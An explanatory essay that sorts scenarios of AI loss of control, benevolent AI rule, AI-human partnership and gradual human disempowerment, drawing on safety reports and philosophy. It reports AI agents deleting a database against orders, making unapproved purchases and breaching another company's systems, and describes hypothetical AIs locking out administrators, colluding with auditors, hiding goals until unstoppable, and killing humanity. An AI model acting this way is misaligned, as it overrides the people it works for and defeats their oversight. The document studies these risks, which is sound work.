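# Humanity Managed by AI: How Loss of Control, Managed Coexistence and Partnership Are Told Apart

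## The three families of scenario and the terms they rest on

Arguments about advanced AI tend to concentrate on whether people will stay in charge of the machines or be wiped out by them. In many other scenarios, humanity survives, perhaps in great comfort, while AI systems hold some or all of the power over how people live. These scenarios fall roughly into three families: loss of control, managed coexistence and partnership.

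Suppose an AI runs a city's water, hospitals and police. In the first version nobody can stop it, and it serves ends of its own. The engineers' passwords no longer work, the police take their orders from the same system, and the water flows for as long as that suits whatever the AI is pursuing. This is loss of control: people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. (Authors differ on how severe and how lasting the loss must be.)

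In the second city, the AI looks after the residents, the hospitals are good and the streets are safe, but the residents cannot overrule the AI. If they vote to close a hospital wing that it has decided to keep, the wing stays open. This is managed coexistence, in which people survive under AI systems that have the final say over them. When the AI mainly limits what people can do, for example by stopping them from building a rival AI, the narrower term is containment of humans.

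In the third city, residents and AI systems each hold rights that a court enforces against the other. A resident can get a court order that makes the AI restore her water supply, and the AI can get one that stops the council from deleting it. This is partnership, specifically "enfranchised" partnership, because each side's standing includes rights.

Most city software today belongs to none of the three families. A council that buys a program to time its traffic lights has delegated a task and can switch the program off if the junctions jam.

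The three cities might look alike to a visitor. All of them have running water, at least for now, and good service is weak evidence about who is in charge. The differences appear when residents and the AI want incompatible things. The first two cities also overlap, because residents of both are unable to stop the AI and have therefore lost control in the broad sense. These two differ in how the AI uses its position.

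### Agents, superintelligence and alignment

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It makes plans, uses software tools and may pass work to other agents. A system that draws up a hospital rota, messages the nurses and books temporary staff is an agent, while a chatbot that answers a question about the rota hardly counts.

Superintelligence is a level of ability. IEEE's *hyper intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' association, gives the common definition of it as an artificial system that far outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. That breadth separates such a system from a chess program. The AI in the city need not be superintelligent. It might hold its position only because nobody else still knows how to run the pumps.

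An AI is aligned if its goals match what its makers or users intended. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a work on legal personality, separates the alignment problem from the control problem. The alignment problem is whether the goals of a system more capable than humans would stay consistent with human values, and the control problem is whether humans could contain or deactivate it. Either problem can arise without the other. A misaligned program that engineers can switch off poses an alignment problem but no control problem. The AI of the second city may be well aligned and still impossible for anyone to stop.

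The definition of alignment is complicated because the intentions of a system's makers can differ from other people's values. A police system that does exactly what the mayor wanted is aligned with the mayor, but the residents it watches day and night may object, and calling the system "aligned" does not answer their objection.

### The singleton

Residents of a city can move to a neighbouring one, but much of the older literature considers a world in which people have nowhere else to go. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used "singleton", a term from set theory, for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

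The term "singleton" doesn't specify who or what the agency is. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. Even a moral code could qualify, if everyone adopted it and enforced it on everyone else. A singleton could therefore appear in any of the three families. A world republic run by people would be a singleton with humans in charge. A constitution that bound both humans and AI systems might also be one, since Bostrom allows a singleton to contain many independent agents whose elected representatives decide its goals.

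Two of Bostrom's observations matter for managed coexistence. First, a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, acting only as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security, so people could live under a final authority they never encounter. Second, when a single state goes bad, its rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and better-run countries offer a model for reform or revolution. A bad singleton would have no rivals to overtake it, take in its people or serve as a model, and surveillance might make it permanent. But Bostrom also notes that independent powers may be unable to solve some problems without a singleton, above all arms races. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton of some kind would eventually form.

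### Three meanings of "control"

"Control" has three senses in discussions of AI. A politician who calls for humans to keep control of AI means human authority over AI systems, which is the practical ability to direct, correct and stop them. A novelist who writes that the machines took control means the AI's power over the world. "AI control" is also the name of an engineering field. The meaning of a sentence such as "we need more control research" depends on which sense the speaker has in mind.

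In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people can lose control without AI systems gaining it, so the first two meanings are distinct. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They also distinguish losing control of an AI from losing control of the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. In their example, a farmer with a fine harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. If AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts, judges lose some of their ability to establish what happened, even though no AI has taken over their role.

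On this account, being in control requires four things, which the city example illustrates. Residents must be able to set and revise goals, which they cannot do if the council never agrees on anything. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, which breaks if an AI filters every reading they get from the reservoir. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, so a city that has dismissed all its engineers is in trouble when a water main bursts. The goals of the parts must also fit the goals of the whole, which they do not if a hospital system cuts waiting times by turning away difficult patients.

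Control also depends on which person or group we mean, and at what level of decision. The mayor may have control while the residents do not. Residents may have lost any say over bus routes but kept the more important power to dismiss the council. The claim that "humans are in control" is therefore incomplete until we specify which humans and what they control.

This definition is broad enough to cover clogged courts, and Chin and colleagues themselves say that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time, so it does little to distinguish the first city. It also fits the second city awkwardly. A resident who wants to raise a family, run a bakery and visit the sea can set and achieve all those goals under a kindly AI, so by this definition she has a great deal of control. She lacks it only if she wants to change who governs the city. Much of the disagreement about managed coexistence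 is over whether that one missing power outweighs all the others.

In 2022 Sven Nyholm questioned whether human control over AI is always good. As Chin and colleagues summarise his argument, self-control is usually good, but control over others can amount to slavery. If some AI systems came to count as "others" in the relevant sense, complete human control over them would need a justification. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI is still desirable. Their exchange is one way people arrive at the idea of partnership.

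### Labels that authors use differently

"Managed coexistence" and "enfranchised partnership" are labels for families of scenario, and neither has a settled meaning in the literature. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "coexistence" for an enduring arrangement in which AI activity remains subject to effective correction, restriction and replacement, with no need to treat AI systems as persons. People keep the final say in that arrangement, so it is close to ordinary delegation and nearly the reverse of the second city. A reader who misses the difference could take an argument for human oversight as an argument for living under AI rule.

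The term "partnership" is also imprecise. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes legal personhood for AI systems, including ownership of the computing resources they need and of their own weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. The proposal leaves open which systems would qualify and how to count agents that can copy themselves. Counting is a serious problem for any version of partnership that gives AI systems votes, because an AI in the third city could make ten thousand copies of itself just before an election.

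In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used an ensemble of language models to break down the arguments in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. Speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unspoken, against about 9% of their factual ones. Yet on existential risk, opposing guests differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs. Agreeing on vocabulary would not have reconciled the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the far more pessimistic Roman Yampolskiy, for example. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

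Definitions and values mattered more when the subject was AI companionship. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a chatbot-companion company, cited measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest the measurements, but he doubted that relief found with an artificial partner was the good anyone had set out to measure. People would probably have a similar dispute about the second city. They could agree on every forecast about its hospitals and crime rates and still disagree about whether its residents had lost something important.

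### Who has the final say, and who can enforce their standing

Much of the difference between these scenarios depends on who has the final say when people and AI systems want incompatible things, and on whether the weaker side has standing that it can enforce. A right that the stronger side can cancel at will is closer to a permission. The AI of the second city might publish a generous charter of residents' rights, but if it can amend the charter alone, the residents' standing depends on its goodwill.

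| Arrangement | Who has the final say | Can the weaker side enforce its standing? |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | People | No: people can switch the AI off |
| Loss of control | The AI, or nobody | No |
| Managed coexistence | The AI | No |
| Partnership | Neither side alone | Yes, if enforcement works |

Delegation is managed coexistence with the roles reversed, since AI systems today are in roughly the same position as the residents of the second city. The two questions also don't separate loss of control from managed coexistence. That distinction depends on what the AI does with its power, which can change. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which two AI systems announce themselves as the new government, win a war with the help of the people who accept them, and rule over the survivors. Later they build a robot economy that doesn't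 need humans. The survivors don't notice, because they no longer have the power to investigate security matters, and the systems then harvest them along with the rest of the biosphere. The story is invented and is not evidence of what will happen, but it shows why enforceable standing matters even to people whose rulers treat them well, or at least leave them alone.

The difficult term in the last row of the table is "enforcement". *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes humans and AI without a third-party enforcer as living in a world of statelessness. The third city has a court, but the AI runs the police who must carry out its judgments. *From Slaves to Synths?* extends the problem to law in general. Licences, liability and sanctions work only where the state can compel obedience, and a superintelligence might foresee every attempt to restrain it or manipulate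 officials into going along. *Against Coercion* proposes mutual policing, because human citizens and the other AI citizens would share an interest in suppressing any AI that tried to seize power. This requires several AI systems that are strong enough together to stop the defector and have more to gain from the existing order than from joining the defector, so it can't work in a city with only one AI.

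### Why the question has become public

By late 2026 AI agents were doing work that made these questions feel less remote. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay of 28 November, describes AI's progress from chatbots in 2024 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in 2026. Agents also help to build the next AI systems. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, quoted by Faisal, Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) warned of "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. Teslo (2026) had already reported, in *Handing over humanity*, that many people in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better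 outcomes, and a public dispute followed. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), wants this principle at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. Taken literally, the principle rules out the first two cities. It may also rule out the third, where residents cannot switch off an AI whose existence a court protects.

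## Loss of control and AI takeover

Burnham's principle is that humans must always retain control over AI, but official documents define loss of control differently. A government could therefore follow the principle under one definition while breaking it under another.

### How official documents define loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, uses "loss of control" only for extreme cases, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are beyond anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". These scenarios vary in severity, and some experts think they could end in humanity's marginalisation or extinction.

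The European definition requires much less. It comes from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET at Georgetown University. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote the key phrase: humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The phrase sets no minimum harm or duration.

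The two definitions therefore cover different outcomes. They also have different time horizons, because the Code's wording fits events that have already happened. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Its users couldn't reliably direct it, so on a literal reading of the Code they had lost control. The case falls far short of the Safety Report's definition, because the users regained control easily.

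Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant loss of control to include deleted databases. Their stronger argument is that the Code classes loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the European market and be capable of spreading at scale. One firm's lost data hardly meets that definition. They also point out that the research literature contains no detailed loss-of-control scenario with so small an outcome, but this is weaker evidence because few people would write a detailed scenario about a minor incident.

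The Safety Report's definition of loss of control has changed. The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which left it uncertain whether a case would count if recovery was possible but ruinous. Under the 2026 wording, it does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the new definition and treats extremely costly recovery and impossible recovery as separate practical problems. If recovery would be extremely costly, governments need a response plan, which in the worst case means switching off power and networks that billions of people depend on. If recovery would be impossible, only work done beforehand can help. The line between the two can move. For example, a physical shutdown switch at a power station, out of reach of any software, might make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though still extremely costly.

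In September 2026, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, defined loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, which is closer to the European definition. The panel was assessing an incident from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People halted the breach. While it lasted, the agents were arguably out of control in the panel's sense, but not in the Safety Report's unless stopping them was extremely costly. The definitions don't come from rival camps, since the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel, chaired the Safety Report and chaired one of the working groups behind the Code's safety chapter.

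The incident also made part of the Safety Report out of date. In February the report listed three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity. It judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough for this to happen. By September Bengio was saying that a real system had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

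Definitions also differ on whether people can lose control without any system working against them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. The Safety Report confines its main discussion to active loss. Gruetzemacher uses the report's definition but adds dependence on AI back in as "accidental" loss of control, a category that also includes groups of AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to intervene.

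The words "anyone's control" also exclude cases where somebody still controls the AI systems. If a general commands an army of AI systems that nobody else can stop, this is not loss of control in the Safety Report's sense, however helpless the rest of the population may be.

### Degrees of severity and persistence

To find out what researchers have in mind when they talk about loss of control, Stix and colleagues collected 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They applied three filters:

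1. The work had to contain a scenario, which could be either a detailed story or a detailed argument about how an AI system might cause some outcome.
2. The scenario had to fit at least one of four definitions: the Code's, the 2025 Safety Report's, the one in the Singapore Consensus of that year, or one in a bill that two US senators had introduced. Forty scenarios passed.
3. The outcome had to be definite enough for a rough estimate of its economic cost. Only 12 scenarios passed this test.

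They then placed the 12 on a graph with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves stopping both the AI and any harmful process it has already set off. If an AI released a virus, for example, engineers might switch the AI off within an hour, but doctors might still be fighting the epidemic years later.

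Stix and colleagues used economic cost to stand for severity, on the grounds that worse disasters generally cost more. They used it for persistence too, because longer ones also cost more. The position of a scenario on either axis is

$$100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{cost in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

so a cost of one dollar sits at 0 and a cost of 550 trillion dollars at 100. The logarithm squeezes the top of the scale. An economic collapse like the Great Depression, which they price at 16.7 trillion dollars, comes out at about 90, only ten points below human extinction.

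The taxonomy divides this scale into three degrees.

| Degree | Where it lies | Scenarios among the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Below about 1.4 billion dollars | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Between that threshold and existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Existential catastrophe, such as human extinction | 4 |

The lower threshold comes from a 2011 US Department of Homeland Security assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least a billion dollars. Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. The upper boundary is only illustrative.

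For Deviation, the paper had to use real events. In one, OpenAI's agent Operator was told only to find the cheapest option, but it bought it without asking. The user was probably annoyed, but the damage was small and the agent was easy to stop. The paper concludes that such cases fall short of loss of control, though some may be early warnings of it.

"CyberChain Reaction", a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, illustrates bounded loss of control. An AI system spreads through the economy because it is good at preventing cyberattacks. In 2028 it begins to pursue perfect security, treats human delays as a risk and locks administrators out. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but recovery is slow because the AI has embedded itself in firmware and backups. Stix and colleagues estimate the cost at 13.3 trillion dollars by supposing that Hurricane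 Sandy or Hurricane Maria had hit the whole United States. The estimates based on the two hurricanes differ by a factor of about twenty, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

The taxonomy's strict cases include a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which an AI comes to see the remaining humans as an impediment. In 2030 it silently infects almost everyone with biological weapons, activates the weapons with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. The taxonomy puts the cost of extinction at $543.5 trillion by averaging the world's total wealth with an older estimate based on the value of a life.

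The method has a serious limitation for studying scenarios in which people survive. Each scenario has the same dollar figure on both axes, so every point falls on the diagonal and the graph contains only one measurement. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence can diverge, but leave such cases to future research. The city whose residents live comfortably under an AI they cannot overrule is an extreme case, because the loss of control could hardly be more persistent and its economic cost might be zero.

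Stix and colleagues also put disempowerment outside their scope, along with all good outcomes, although two of the four "strict" scenarios started as arguments about it. The philosopher Leonard Dung defined permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. People could survive such a condition, but Dung argued that extinction was its most likely form. Joe Carlsmith described extinction as one salient route to disempowerment. Stix and colleagues counted both scenarios as extinction, and they list how to measure disempowerment when nobody dies as an open question.

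They also treat a malfunction, whether misalignment or an ordinary software failure, as a necessary trigger for loss of control, so a deliberate transfer of power to an AI that works as intended would not count. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes a broader view and allows that people could lose control by choosing to release highly autonomous systems.

### Takeover and the goals of the AI

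"Loss of control" describes what people can no longer do, and "takeover" also describes who decides instead. In 2021, two AI safety researchers compared seven existing takeover stories and defined takeover, for all seven, as a situation in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that are undesirable by human standards.

Three variables were enough to tell the stories apart. The first is speed, or whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or improve in small steps. The second is whether one system takes over ("unipolar") or many do ("multipolar"). The third is alignment, which covers both the systems' goals and how they acquired them. In an outer failure, the training objective rewards the wrong thing, such as maximum production regardless of the harm. In an inner failure, the objective may be fine, but the system learns a different goal during training,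 perhaps gaining influence, because influence kept helping it score well.

The classic "brain in a box" story is fast and unipolar. A single system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's, and nobody can then reverse the outcome. The cause may be an outer or an inner alignment failure, but the distinction probably matters little in practice, since in both cases the system pursues influence and can seize it.

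In the first part of "What failure looks like", the change is slow and involves many systems, and the failure is one of outer alignment. AI systems across the economy become very good at hitting measurable targets, and those targets drift away from what people care about. Eventually people cannot change course. The 2021 comparison gave human extinction even odds in this story and suggested that something like modern civilisation might continue instead.

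Even in scenarios where AI takes over slowly, a quiet period is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A slow takeover leaves time for warnings. For example, inspectors could catch an AI that runs a factory colluding with the AI that audits it, and the scandal might prompt reform. But systems that plan far enough ahead would predict that they would be caught, and would behave well until they could no longer be stopped.

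Because of the clause about goals, an AI that makes all the most important decisions has not taken over in the 2021 sense if people would endorse its goals, even if nobody can reverse the arrangement. The well-meaning AI that runs the second city has therefore not taken it over. Yet the residents have lost control under the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which contains no condition about goals.

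It is less clear whose standards decide which goals are undesirable. An AI might pursue economic growth in a way that most citizens approve of but that horrifies a large minority. One reader of the comparison objected that listing only disasters hid the blurry border between takeover and peaceful cooperation. A co-author accepted some blurring, but expected that in most futures people would either keep control or lose more and more of it. The co-author argued that no takeover has occurred if people cooperate and compete with AI systems, get what they want and still influence the future. This doesn't settle the case of residents under a kindly AI, who get what they want but do not influence the future.

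### When AI gains power, do people lose it?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales argues that even if AI systems become powerful, it does not follow without further premises that people will become powerless. Writers on takeover often infer the second claim directly from the first. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems acquire great power, and asks what else would have to be true for people to lose theirs.

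His analysis rests on two notions of power. *Power over* someone is, roughly, the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. *Power to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. A hermit with good tools and plenty of food, for example, has a lot of *power to* but no *power over* anyone.

"AI empowerment" normally refers to "power to". Bales follows Carlsmith in defining power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Money, energy and computing equipment all qualify. Some researchers expect AI systems to seek power because these resources are useful for almost any goal.

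"Human disempowerment", by contrast, can mean three things. Bales calls them domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

Domination is being subject to someone's illegitimate power. Legitimacy matters because power over people doesn't always disempower them. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales accepts that sufficiently powerful AI systems would plausibly dominate people in the sense of being able to control them, and he focuses on whether they would actually do so.

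Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a good life, including the power to get food and shelter and form friendships. Disenfranchisement happens when humanity as a species loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Even a world under one human dictator would not meet this definition, because a human would still be making those decisions.

The simple argument for human disempowerment is that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and AI systems will gain power, so people will lose it. The first premise is true of domination, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate, but not of "power to", the ability to do things, which is the kind of power AI systems are supposed to gain. Bales gives the example of a researcher who cures cancer. The researcher grows rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients. If an AI found the cure and spent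 the proceeds on more computers, it would gain power without people losing any.

People can also lose power without AI gaining power over them. Bales imagines AI systems that leave humans in charge of most of the Earth's resources and use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation of their own. In one version, people have weapons so destructive that attacking them isn't worth the risk. The AI systems cannot order anyone about, but people have no say over nearly all of civilisation's future. Bales calls this disenfranchisement. He concedes that some would not call it disempowerment, because people could still run a flourishing society, and he leaves the question partly open.

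#### From power over people to disempowerment

Bales finds two ways to supply the extra steps that a valid argument needs. One starts from reasons an AI might have to seek power over people. Their labour could be useful to it, and if left to themselves they might shut it down or build a rival.

Both reasons depend on the AI's abilities being in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. A system that is too weak can't control people, while one that is strong enough may have no use for their work and nothing to fear from their anger. If capabilities improve gradually, AI might pass through a stage where it can dominate people and has reason to. But such a stage may not exist, or it might be brief, and the AI would leave people alone afterwards.

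The argument for disempowerment also requires that force work better for an AI than trade. An AI could hire people instead of conquering them, and some theories of international relations hold that trade makes war less likely by giving both sides more to lose. An attack would invite retaliation from people, who could use whatever AI systems were still on their side. Trade wouldn't remove the worry entirely, because an economic partner can gradually gain control, but the argument would then also have to explain how that happens.

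How much an AI with power over people would interfere in their lives depends on its goals. If it only needs to remove a threat, it might restrict a few dangerous technologies, much as governments do now. Bales sees more danger in "broadly scoped" goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. An AI told to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more labour, and even slight human interference would hinder it. Unlike an AI with a small task, it would also have a reason to steer civilisation as a whole.

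#### From power to do things to disempowerment

The other argument doesn't assume that an AI wants to control anyone. An AI can gain the means to pursue its own goals in ways that deprive people of the means to pursue theirs. For example, it might divert a river to cool its computers. The farms downstream would dry up, even though the AI had never given the farmers an order and wanted nothing from them.

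This scenario does not require a Goldilocks zone, because people who are neither useful nor dangerous to an AI can still be in its way. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the extreme case, in which an AI might find another use for the atoms in human bodies. Such an outcome again requires goals that no finite amount of resources would satisfy. An AI with modest goals would probably take modest quantities, although a very large number of such systems could together strip the land of resources.

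Bales ends with ten empirical claims that matter to whether AI empowerment would produce human disempowerment. In simplified form, they are:

1. Some AI systems will be driven by goals.
2. Some of these goals will be broadly scoped.
3. People won't have enough control over the goals to make them compatible with human flourishing.
4. The goals will give AI systems a reason to seek power.
5. Some goal-driven systems will greatly outperform people at relevant tasks.
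6. Goal-driven systems will outnumber people.
7. People will voluntarily give such systems a great deal of power.
8. The Goldilocks zone exists.
9. Force will serve AI systems better than peaceful cooperation, both for obtaining labour and for removing threats.
10. AI systems will seek power in circumstances where their gain disempowers others.

The argument doesn't depend on every claim, and disempowerment would not be certain even if all ten were true. Claims 8 and 9 matter mainly to the argument from power over people, so evidence against them would do little to reassure the farmers by the river. The radical versions of both arguments depend mostly on claim 2.

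In 2024 Bales thought the case for the strongest claims was speculative, and he guessed that AI would not seek power insatiably. Some of the ten claims now look better supported. AI agents that pursue goals are ordinary products, so claim 1 needs little defence. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do, which supports claim 3. Claim 2 is less well supported, because an agent may cheat, lie and break into a computer for a goal as small as passing a test.

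### People who survive and live well

Bales assumes for most of his argument that the AI's goals include no respect for human flourishing. He relaxes this in one version of the Milky Way case, where AI systems with a minimal concern for people leave them the Earth but don't govern anyone there. His three categories still help describe a kindly AI ruler. In the second city, a resident can raise a family and run a bakery, so she isn't incapacitated. But no human has a real say in the city's future, and if the whole world were like this, humanity would be disenfranchised.

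Whether she is dominated depends on what makes power illegitimate. Bales discusses two views he finds in the philosopher Amy Allen's work. On the first, power over a person is domination unless its holder uses it for that person's benefit. On the second, it is domination unless the person benefits, whatever the holder's motive. Bales prefers the first, stricter view, under which an AI that enriched people merely as a side effect would still dominate them. An AI that governed the resident out of real concern for her would pass both tests. But unlike the basketball coach, it would not have the consent of the people it directs.

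Definitions framed in terms of bad outcomes are hard to apply when people welcome everything the AI does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes loss of control as models departing from their authorised limits until an operator can no longer prevent or constrain "undesired outcomes". Suppose an AI has left those limits, but the people living under it like all the results. The operator has lost the ability to stop it, though nobody has yet needed to. Under this definition, it is unclear whether control has already been lost or will be lost only when those people want something else.

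Gruetzemacher is more definite about what permanent loss of control would be like. He notes that it need not mean extinction or catastrophe, but thinks the likely outcomes range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and that they would be locked in indefinitely. Someone who looks forward to benevolent AI rule could accept his definition but reject this forecast.

How we judge a loss of control also depends on who held power before. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control to AI differs from a democracy's. It also matters whether people and AI systems already share a society. If they did, and the AI systems were numerous and had moral status, it might be just for the AI systems to have most of the influence. People deciding today whether to create such a society could accept that and still have good reason not to create it.

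## Gradual disempowerment

Stix and colleagues treat a malfunction as a necessary trigger for loss of control, but other researchers describe people losing power while every machine works as intended and nobody seizes control. A firm might replace its accountants with software because the software is cheaper, a ministry might let an AI draft its regulations because the drafts are better, and a lonely man might talk to a chatbot because it is always available. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that enough replacements of this kind could permanently deprive humanity of influence over its own civilisation.

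### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures give people a good deal of what they want. They call this alignment, a word that usually describes AI systems. They don't claim that this alignment is complete or just, but they ask what has kept it in place.

Some of people's influence over institutions comes from deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting companies. According to "Gradual Disempowerment", most of it is implicit and exists because institutions can't run without people. Someone who buys a cup of coffee relies on farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who work for wages and have never thought about her. She can pay because somebody wants her work too. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP,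 so most of the economy consists of people producing things for other people.

States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and do clerical work. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed rulers towards more inclusive and responsive institutions. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Dependence on people has also constrained culture, though more loosely. Ideas needed human believers to spread, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. This limited the damage a bad idea could do, but often still allowed far too much.

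### What happens when the need goes

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. AI could also compete for the jobs that displaced workers would move into. A company that has a person check every decision would then lose business to one that doesn't, and a student would hesitate to spend six years training for a profession that might soon be automated. The resulting shortage of trained people would give employers another reason to use AI.

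As institutions come to need people less, Kulveit and colleagues expect people's deliberate and implicit influence over them to weaken. A strike can't hurt a firm with no staff. People without wages buy less, so production shifts towards whoever is still buying, which may increasingly mean AI systems acting for companies. Ministers who rely on AI to interpret, propose and draft laws may end up signing decisions they can't assess. Automated police have no relatives in a crowd who might make them hold back. A creed that harms people could outlive its human followers if AI systems kept passing it on.

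The harm depends on how far disempowerment goes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to obtain necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

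One institution could restrain another, as when governments regulate markets, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence laws and attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, it protects their incomes but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. People's loss of economic influence therefore speeds up their loss of political influence, and a government that answers less to its citizens is less likely to protect their place in the economy.

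Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it. Companies that sell AI lobby against regulation to protect their profits, and governments fund AI to keep up with their rivals. The early stages may even be pleasant. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers would then have the most bargaining power while their wages were still rising, which is when they would have little reason to use it.

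### A worked example: taxes and leverage

In a hypothetical example, a state raises 1,000 billion crowns a year, 60% of it from taxes on human labour. Some years later it raises the same amount, but only 10% comes from labour taxes, and most of the rest comes from the profits of AI companies.

Suppose workers demand rent support costing 30 billion a year and threaten to strike for a year. The government cares only about its budget, and every worker pays the same tax.

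| | Labour taxes at 60% of revenue | Labour taxes at 10% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost if a tenth of workers strike | 60 billion | 10 billion |
| Cost of meeting the demand | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| Cheaper choice for the government | Concede | Sit out the strike |
| Share of workers who must strike before conceding is cheaper | Over 5% | Over 30% |

The government's reasons to look after people also change when nobody is protesting. Suppose better schools would cost 20 billion a year and eventually raise earnings, and so labour taxes, by 5%. When labour taxes are 600 billion a year, the schools bring in 30 billion, a net gain of 10 billion. If labour taxes fall to 100 billion, the schools bring in only 5 billion, a net loss of 15 billion. Revenue alone would justify building the schools in the first case, but the government would need another reason in the second.

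Total revenue matters as well as labour's share of it. If AI made the country four times as rich, labour taxes at 10% of revenue would bring in 400 billion, and the rent support would cost less than 1% of the budget. The government might well grant it, but could also refuse more safely than before, because a strike by every worker in the country would cost it a tenth of its revenue instead of more than half.

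Everyone in this example can still vote, but citizens can do less if the government ignores the result. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue, as evidence that governments become less responsive when they need their citizens' taxes less. The evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that representation must collapse. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, although most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax.

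### Slow paths that end in a crash

"Gradual" describes how disempowerment happens but doesn't specify how it ends. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

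Kasirzadeh's thought experiment takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, attackers use networks of household devices against power grids, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. A healthy society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave it so fragile that a modest shock could spread from one system to the next. Kasirzadeh compares this accumulation to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission looks minor. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so it is hard to tell in advance whether a society is approaching one.

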